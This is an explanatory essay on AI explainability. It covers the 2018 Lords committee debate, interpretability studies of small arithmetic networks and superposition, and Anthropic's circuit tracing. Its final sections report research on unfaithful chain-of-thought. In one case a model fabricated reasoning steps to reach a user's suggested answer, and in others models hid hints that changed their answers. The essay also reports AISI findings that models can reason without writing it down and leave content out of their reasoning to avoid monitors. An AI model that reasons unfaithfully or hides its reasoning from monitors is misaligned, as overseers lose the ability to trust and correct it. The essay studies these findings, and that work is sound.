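The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the committee treated opacity as mainly a problem of deep learning. Several witnesses had said that many other AI systems are no harder to understand than ordinary software.

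The committee distinguished technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system is built, from explainability, which means the system can present the information and logic behind a decision. It recognised that source code often doesn't show why a system made a particular decision, because the code contains neither the data used in that case nor a record of how the system processed them. It expected explainability to be more useful to most citizens and consumers.

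Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to the committee a test for when to insist on an explanation in advance. He distinguished systems whose decision-making people can explain before use from those whose behaviour they can discover only afterwards, by testing them in the same circumstances. He would accept the second kind where the benefits to society are large and money can compensate for any loss, but not where fundamental rights are at risk. On this view, wrongly refusing someone a loan might be tolerable if the bank compensates them, but wrongly refusing someone parole would not be. The test is less clear for medicine, where the benefits may be very large but money cannot make up for a patient's death.

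The committee considered technical transparency "imperative" for particular safety-critical uses. It said regulators in those fields must be able to require more transparent forms of AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy", but its proposal would leave each regulator to decide when to do so.

The committee's other conclusion is much broader and leaves less room for judgement. The committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For deep neural networks, this "may mean delaying their deployment for particular uses" until someone finds a solution. Both conclusions cover an autopilot, but only this one covers a system that decides on mortgages.

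A "full" explanation may not satisfy anyone because, as Alan Fern had pointed out, a complete trace of a deep network's activity would be unintelligible to a human. A short explanation may satisfy people even if it is false. The committee didn't say how to tell when an explanation is good enough, and left the guidance to a new government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to write in consultation with others. The proposed delay also has no end date. More than eight years later, IBM still describes deep networks as inherently opaque, so on a strict reading the delay would not be over.

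The committee acknowledged more openly than IBM that requiring transparent systems could reduce accuracy. Suppose that an opaque system misses 10 tumours in every 100 and the best transparent one misses 15. A regulator who requires the transparent system accepts five more missed tumours, unless doctors who can follow its reasoning catch at least five of its mistakes. The committee did not estimate how often regulators would face such a choice. It relied on witnesses who said that decision trees are easier to understand and that neural networks can be more accurate, given the right data. In the pneumonia case, requiring a transparent system would have sacrificed almost no accuracy. Rudin holds that the same is true of many high-stakes decisions. If she is right, regulators could often require transparent systems with little loss of accuracy.

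The committee warned that regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in "significant and sensitive areas of life" if companies did not make their systems more intelligible. In the same summary, it judged that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. It therefore wanted bodies such as the medicines regulator to be able to prohibit opaque systems, and did not propose a general ban.

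### The government's reply

In its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (June 2018), the government agreed that transparency matters but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter the development of AI. It said transparency might be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. Its reply to these recommendations neither granted nor refused the power the committee wanted for regulators.

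The Department of Health and Social Care objected most sharply. It feared that the committee's rule would disrupt work already under way, because many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning. The government added that insisting on transparency could deny patients "an important component of their care". This is a serious point, but it holds only if the tool works, and the government spoke of "likely benefits" without saying what evidence would establish them.

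The department preferred methods that would "mitigate or bypass the black box problem". It suggested explaining how much weight an algorithm gives to its inputs, and using counterfactuals, which identify a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a model classed an 86-year-old with pneumonia as high risk, a counterfactual might be that it would have classed the same patient as low risk at age 60.

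Unlike many other explanations of opaque models, a counterfactual can be checked by anyone with access to the model, who can change the input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. For the pneumonia network, the counterfactual "without asthma, this patient would have counted as high risk" would have alarmed any doctor. But a typical patient's record allows many counterfactuals, and a program that reports only the smallest change that alters the output might mention age or blood pressure but not asthma. The method works best for someone who already suspects a fault and knows which input to change.

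### Licensing by test results

Seven researchers from the University of Edinburgh, including Robert Fisher and Alan Bundy, had proposed a different condition to the Lords committee. They considered the decisions of deep learning systems "completely unintelligible" and thought it more practical to judge results. They said regulators should "only license critical AI systems that satisfy a set of standardised tests", whatever mechanism the systems use.

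This proposal would also keep products off the market. The Edinburgh researchers agreed with the committee that a company should have to meet a condition before using AI where errors are grave, but disagreed about what the condition should be. One advantage of theirs is that a regulator can give the same test to a neural network, a list of rules and a human being. Another is that a company can't pass by telling a plausible story. A demanding test might well have caught the fault in Watson for Oncology, whose maker could readily describe its training.

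However, a test can only cover the situations its designers include. ALVINN would have passed a four-mile driving test on the stretch before the bridge. The pneumonia network did well on new patients because they had received the same hospital care as those it learned from. To find grounds for rejecting it, a regulator would have had to observe what happened when doctors followed its advice. The Edinburgh proposal therefore depends on the quality of its tests, which for some uses would have to be trials with real patients or drivers. Regulators would also need to repeat the tests whenever the maker retrained the system.

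IBM had once made a similar argument. Its *Learning to trust AI systems* compared trust in AI to trust in a cash machine or a car's brakes, which people acquire through repeated experience. Few users of a cash machine know how it works. The comparison suits frequent, visible outcomes better than rare ones. Customers notice at once if a cash machine keeps their money, but a doctor who sends home one asthmatic a month would need years to notice a pattern.

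Nvidia, whose chips train many of the world's deep networks, saw even less need for a special rule. It told the Lords committee that machine learning algorithms are often much shorter and simpler than conventional software, and so in some respects easier to inspect. This is true of the code, but ALVINN's behaviour depended on its learned weights, so Pomerleau had to investigate those.

Timothy Lanfear, an engineering director at Nvidia, made a better argument in person. He said that people already depend on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and that engineers can break AI down into pieces and test whether each does what they expect. Engineers make aircraft and operating systems reliable this way. The method works well for an AI product made of separate parts, such as a camera, a network that detects pedestrians and a program that applies the brakes. It is harder to apply inside the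 network, because no engineer decided what each unit would do. Two of ALVINN's four hidden units looked harmful until Pomerleau worked out what they were doing.

### "People can't explain how they work"

Some witnesses told the committee that it could not realistically expect more of AI than of people, whose own decisions are often hard to follow. Google had questioned the value of explainable AI on similar grounds, as CIO Australia noted in its report on Rometty's article. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, argued in Sydney in 2017 that people tend to decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Google also told the Lords committee that it was committed to developing interpretable systems and had built a framework for them called Glassbox. Supporting this work is compatible with opposing a rule that only explainable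 systems may be sold.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked for Google, told Wired in December 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations. He argued that people can't explain how they do most things, and that an employer who has to justify a hiring decision will make up a story about what was partly a gut feeling. A network that recognises pedestrians relies on perhaps a billion learned numbers, he said, and if simple rules could do the job, programmers would have written them long ago. Hinton wanted regulators to look at performance instead, for example by running experiments to see whether a system is biased or kills fewer people than a human would.

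In 2020 Hinton described on Twitter a choice between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90%, and asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. Most patients would presumably choose the AI, and they should if the figures are right. But the example takes the 90% as given, and establishing that figure is the hard part. Explanations are most valuable when nobody has good evidence of performance, so the missing one matters little if the 90% comes from a trial with similar patients. If the figure instead comes from old records of patients whom human surgeons had selected and treated, it could be wrong in the same way as the pneumonia predictions.

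The comparison with people also fits some tasks better than others. Drivers have to pass a test to get a licence, but they don't have to explain how they recognise a pedestrian. Judges do have to give reasons. Those reasons may not describe what went on in the judge's brain, but a higher court can check whether they support the ruling and overturn it if they don't. Hinton's objection is strong against a rule that would ban networks from reading X-rays or recognising obstacles. It is much weaker against AI Now's recommendation, which concerned courts and welfare offices, where people already have to give reasons that others can contest.

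A doctor's mistaken hunch about asthma affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues with other hunches may notice it, whereas a single model used in 78 hospitals would repeat its mistake in all of them. This difference in scale is a reason to demand more of a widely used system than of a person, though that could mean stricter testing as easily as explanation.

IBM accepted part of the comparison. Commenting for IBM on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft principles for explainable AI, Hagemann agreed that human explanations were an important baseline. If Norvig and Hinton are right about human explanations, that standard is far lower than Rometty's.

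### The demand in 2025 and 2026

The clearest support for excluding unexplainable systems now comes from proposals about government. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, introduced the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* in September 2024. It would require public authorities to assess the impact of their automated systems and adopt transparency standards, and would forbid them to procure systems incapable of scrutiny. That ban is closer to AI Now's recommendation than to the rule his committee had proposed, because an authority can scrutinise a system's data, errors and effects without a full explanation of each decision. Private members' bills such as this one seldom become law without government support.

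Since 2023, British governments have taken a lighter approach based on five principles for existing regulators, one of which is "appropriate transparency and explainability". The word "appropriate" lets each regulator decide that a particular use needs very little of either. Some fields, such as consumer credit, do have binding duties to give reasons.

The companies that build the largest models have turned the demand for explainable AI into a research goal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that it was basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such important systems work. Rometty's standard would keep those systems off the market. Amodei instead asked for faster research into their inner workings and for rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and Anthropic continued to sell its models.

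## A small network that learned to add: why parameters do not state reasons

The research Amodei asked for depends on people being able to read a network's inner workings. In very small networks, researchers can test how far such reading gets them. One of the smallest useful examples has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

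output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, does the job that tanh did in ALVINN. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The network has only four possible inputs:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function known as XOR. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, the second is 1 only if both are on, and the output is the first minus twice the second. The parameters are the weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2 and the biases 0 and −1. The rule "exactly one" appears nowhere among them, so a reader has to infer it by working through the cases.

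### Different parameters, same function

Multiplying the second hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes it compute ReLU(10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ − 10), which is always ten times its old value. Dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from −2 to −0.2, cancels the change. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, as before. The same works with any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of parameters compute exactly the same function.

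The size of a weight is therefore not a reliable sign of its importance in a ReLU network. Pomerleau could learn something from the large weights on the corners of ALVINN's image because he was comparing weights that fed the same hidden unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar freedom in the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. If someone applied one mathematical transformation to all the lists and undid it in the next layer, the model would behave identically.

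Two networks can also give the same output for every permitted input while working in different ways. The formula ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) gives the right answer in all four rows of the table without counting anything. One unit detects the first input without the second, and the other detects the reverse. If a faulty sensor sent 0.5 on both inputs, the first network would output 1 and the second would output 0. Testing the four normal cases could not reveal this difference.

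### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a small network had learned from examples. They had trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. In modular addition, totals wrap around when they reach the modulus, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network had 512 ReLU units and, going by its dimensions, more than 220,000 parameters.

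The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The algorithm the network had learned is easiest to follow on a clock face, where addition is modulo 12 and each hour is 30°. The numbers 9 and 7 become angles of 270° and 210°, which add up to 480°. That is one full turn plus 120°, and 120° is 4 o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12.

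The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give a point on a circle. It combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 270° and 210°, these give −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 4, scores 1, and the opposite hour, 10, scores −1.

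The neighbouring hours, 3 and 5, score 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score 0.998. To widen the gap, the network uses several circles at once, with a different distance between consecutive numbers on each. For example, on a second clock face where each step is 150°, the neighbours of the right answer score −0.87. Adding the two faces' scores gives the right answer 2 and every other hour at most 1. The trained network used five such circles, and the researchers call their step sizes its key frequencies.

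### Finding the algorithm and checking it

Nanda, who reverse-engineered the network, started by noticing that the strength of its internal signals rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, showed that the table of numbers representing the inputs consisted almost entirely of six frequencies. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

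The researchers then traced those five frequencies through the network. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The weights leading from the units to the 113 possible answers amounted to ten patterns, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. The algorithm predicts that the network's scores will be a weighted sum of five cosines, and such a sum accounted for 95% of their variation.

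A good match could still have been a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the computation:

- When they replaced the 433 units' outputs with the formulas, accuracy did not change.
- Removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's scores made its errors much worse.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies improved performance, cutting the error measure by 70%.

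These interventions are good evidence that the explanation is faithful. If the network had relied on a different method that resembled this one, removing everything else should have hurt its performance. The explanation is still approximate, since 79 units did not fit the formulas well. It also took a lot of manual work to produce for one small network and one task.

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could trace its development through earlier stages of training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training pairs without them. The algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes and kept developing until about 9,400, while the error on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers.

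For thousands of passes, the inside of the network held information that its test scores did not. A regulator would value such an early signal, but the researchers could define these measures only after analysing the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

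### A second method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply sines by cosines, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each input contributes. When the researchers fixed those contributions in advance, the networks still placed the numbers on circles but combined them by a different method, called the Pizza.

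The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 7 lies towards 8 o'clock, as does the midpoint between 10 and 6. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the opposite direction, towards 2 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints are on the line that joins 2 and 8. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. It can do that with absolute values, which ReLU units produce easily because |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*).

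The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 11 and 5 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint between 10 and 4, so it does not show whether the sum is 4 or 2. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still produce a weak signal. The network again compensates by using several circles. When the researchers left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

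This weakness also helped Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. Only a Pizza network's score for the right answer should fall as the two numbers move further apart on the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each isolated circle's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. As the researchers gradually restored normal attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock. Accuracy could not have revealed the switch, because every network they compared got all the validation examples right.

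Many of the networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later analysis. Even for addition, they had fully explained only a minority of the networks that worked.

### The argument over the explanation

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), based mainly at McGill University, disputed that the Clock and the Pizza were different algorithms. They examined all the units that shared a frequency together instead of one at a time. They found nearly the same flat disc of points in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. Adding two points on a circle, which is the Pizza's first step, produces this disc. After training hundreds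 more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

The same group proposed a more general description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), which compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. On a clock, for example, 4 is the only hour that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The groups are only approximate, because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,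 and experiments with many moduli matched this prediction.

Much of Nanda's explanation still holds after this dispute, including the circles, the key frequencies and the results of removing them. The account of how the network combines the two numbers has changed, and that is the step someone asking "why" would most want to know. A company that sincerely filed the Clock explanation with a regulator in 2023, with experiments to support it, might have had to correct it two years later.

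*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained more of the process, using networks with 512 ReLU units that add modulo 23. Each unit settled on one frequency, and its signal was too noisy to give the answer on its own. Units with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled out, much as in a majority vote.

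He and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of training, why a unit ends up with a particular frequency. Its random starting weights contain several frequencies, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others. A parameter's final value therefore depends partly on the random starting weights. The outcome also depends on the network's size. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with one hidden unit need not produce a single clean frequency.

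### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, the function used in the hand-made example. The network was small enough to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 readings, most of them incompatible with one another.

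The test checked only whether a circuit worked in isolation, so the whole network may hardly use some of those circuits. A stricter test changed the units' values and checked whether the output changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. This did not identify a unique explanation either, because both algorithms the researchers tried passed, in a total of 159 placements within the network. The number of interpretations also rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was idle.

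Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a single explanation, since several could serve equally well. The lack of a single explanation matters more for a law that requires a "full and satisfactory explanation", as the Lords committee proposed, because a company could search through the explanations that pass the test and submit the one that sounds most acceptable. A regulator could guard against this by also asking for evidence that the rest of the network contributes nothing, as Nanda's team provided when they removed everything except the key frequencies.

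### More features than units

The researchers who studied addition had advantages that nobody has with a large network. They knew exactly which function the network was supposed to compute, the mathematics they needed was in textbooks, and they could run all 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher studying a network that recognises pedestrians or predicts deaths from pneumonia has no correct algorithm to look for and cannot test every case.

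Another obstacle is that a feature, a pattern the network has learned to detect, often has no unit of its own. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen by training very small networks to squeeze five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues call it superposition.

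The pentagon works because ReLU can filter out most of the overlap. Suppose five arrows of length 1, labelled A to E in order, are 72° apart. If only A is present, the readings along the arrows are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU leaves only A above zero. If A and C are both present, however, they partly cancel out. Their readings drop to 0.19 each, while B, which lies between them, gets 0.62. After the same bias and ReLU, only B remains above zero, even though the features present are A and C.

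Such mistakes add little to the training loss if the features seldom occur together. In a safety-critical use, rare combinations may matter most, like the bridge that was absent from ALVINN's training data. Superposition also makes the units hard to interpret. A unit that measured the horizontal position of a point in the pentagon would respond to all five features by different amounts, so its activity would not correspond to any single meaning.

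Larger layers have far more room for this. An *n*-dimensional space has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues report that units in large language models rarely seem to match clean features, which fits the theory, but they also wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

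*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important features, and finds a stage at which the features have to overlap and the network still drops some of them. Finding a pattern in superposition therefore doesn't mean that the network represents everything relevant. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that knowing a layer has fewer units than features isn't enough to tell how it computes with them, because several mechanisms are consistent with the same count. It also notes that a layer that carries out a vast number of small logical operations can get a minute fraction of them wrong on average and still make a mistake on most inputs.

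### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Someone who gives up on reading the network can still ask a computer to explain individual outputs, for example by finding the smallest change to the input that would change the output. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how the work needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model, for models whose inputs and output are all yes or no.

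A problem counts as tractable here if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems this fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that the other hard classes in the table are at least as difficult.

| Question about one output | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
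|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the remaining combinations give a yes? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

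The hand-made network shows where the difficulty comes from. Its second hidden unit, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), is 1 only when both inputs are on, so it works as an AND gate. ReLU(1 − *x*) works as a NOT gate. A network with enough of these gates can compute any logical formula, so questions about networks are at least as hard as the same questions about formulas, some of which are known to be very hard. Under a further standard assumption, Barceló and colleagues also proved that, when weights have limited precision, the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

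These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks. They do not give a complete ranking, because trees and linear models each have a question that is hard for them and easy for the other. They also measure a computer's effort, not human understanding. A linear model with 4,000 inputs would do well on the first three questions, but nobody could hold all of it in mind. The researchers do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability.

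The results concern the worst case. They mean that no method is likely to be fast for every possible network, but they are little guide to any particular one. If the pneumonia network's 46 features had all been yes-or-no questions, a computer could have looked for the smallest change by trying all 16,261 ways to alter up to three answers, which would take moments. The search becomes impractical when there are many inputs and the change may be large. If ALVINN's 960 pixels had been either black or white, there would have been more than 10²³ ways to change ten of them. Even then, a program could look for a small change instead of the smallest, though nobody could easily confirm that no smaller one existed.

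## Language models: how much of their reasoning can be read

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular outputs. Such a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each trace explains a single token rather than the whole model.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) begins with a replacement model, a copy of the language model with some parts swapped for more readable ones. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of units process it at each position. Single units are hard to read, probably because of superposition, so the researchers kept the attention and replaced the blocks with a much larger set of features, 30 million for Haiku.

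A computer learns these features by minimising a total of two terms:

loss = Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here *y* is the output of an original block and *ŷ* is the replacement's approximation of it. The first term, summed over the layers, rewards close approximation, while the second, weighted by λ, rewards keeping most features at zero. In Haiku's replacement, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token. A person can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas".

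The replacement imitates the original model only roughly. Haiku's replacement had a reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt by adding the missing amounts back as "error nodes" and fixing attention to the original's pattern. These corrections force the output to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their influence shows how much the explanation leaves out.

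With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

One feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the weight that links them. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would add 1 to the input of "Texas". A program calculates these links, working back from the output token to the words of the prompt, to produce an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so the program prunes the graph. This typically removes nine in ten features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers group the remaining features by hand.

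The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test them, researchers change the features' activity in the original and see whether the output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate step.

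Longer chains are less certain. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any working. The graph for this sum has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "ends in 5", as if the model had memorised that entry in an addition table. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only candidate that ends in 5.

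Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6. The size estimate hardly changed, but the last-digit path shut down and the model confidently answered 98. The final 8 is what adding 9 to 9 would give, as though the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the division into two paths better than they support any exact account of how each path works.

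The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. It helped the model predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the calculation amounts to adding 36 to 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Editing this feature to correct a sum could therefore cause errors in citations, a side effect that editing the asthma term in the readable pneumonia model did not have.

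When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the graph showed no sign of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to do them as its weights were adjusted.

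The false account is hard to detect from outside the model because carrying is a valid method and the answer is correct. A company trying to meet Rometty's demand for explanations could pass on this false account in good faith.

### A quarter of the prompts

Researchers can use the same method to trace a simple medical judgement. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to reduced appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders the model had also represented.

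The pneumonia team lacked this kind of information about its neural network. But the case was a textbook one, and the researchers learned less from a less clear-cut example. Haiku suggested asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

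Anthropic's researchers report that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 100 short answers would take one analyst more than seven working weeks, and about 75 of them might still lack a good explanation.

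Some of the method's gaps matter for safety. It takes attention as given, so it shows what information moved between words but not why. It also explains active features better than inactive ones. In one test, Haiku began to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The graph showed what produced the words but not why the refusal features had stayed inactive, which the researchers had to investigate separately. After an accident, investigators often need to explain why a safeguard failed.

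Outsiders can now look for such failures too. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with published weights.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many newer models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone can read it without special tools, and a second AI system can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in such checks alongside other safety methods. They warned that the checks would miss some misbehaviour and that developers could lose the ability to monitor models this way through their design choices.

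The steps a language model writes out may or may not be the ones it used to reach its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as it wrote. They then gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. Their graph of its computation showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine, so that its written steps appeared to lead to 4.

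The researchers confirmed this by suggesting other answers. In the cosine problem, the model's working consistently arrived at the suggested number, while in the square-root problem it always reached the correct result. Anyone who can change the prompt and rerun the model can do this check without access to the network's interior, provided they suspect that the hint matters.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, ran this kind of test on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. A reader relying on that reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

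A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these rates may be a poor guide to harder tasks. If a problem is too long for a model to solve internally, the model has to do part of the calculation in its written steps, and a reader can learn something from them. But the amount a model can do without writing has risen sharply, which makes this less reassuring.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used mathematics problems to test how much reasoning language models can do without writing it down. According to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over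 tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often that happens in ordinary use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

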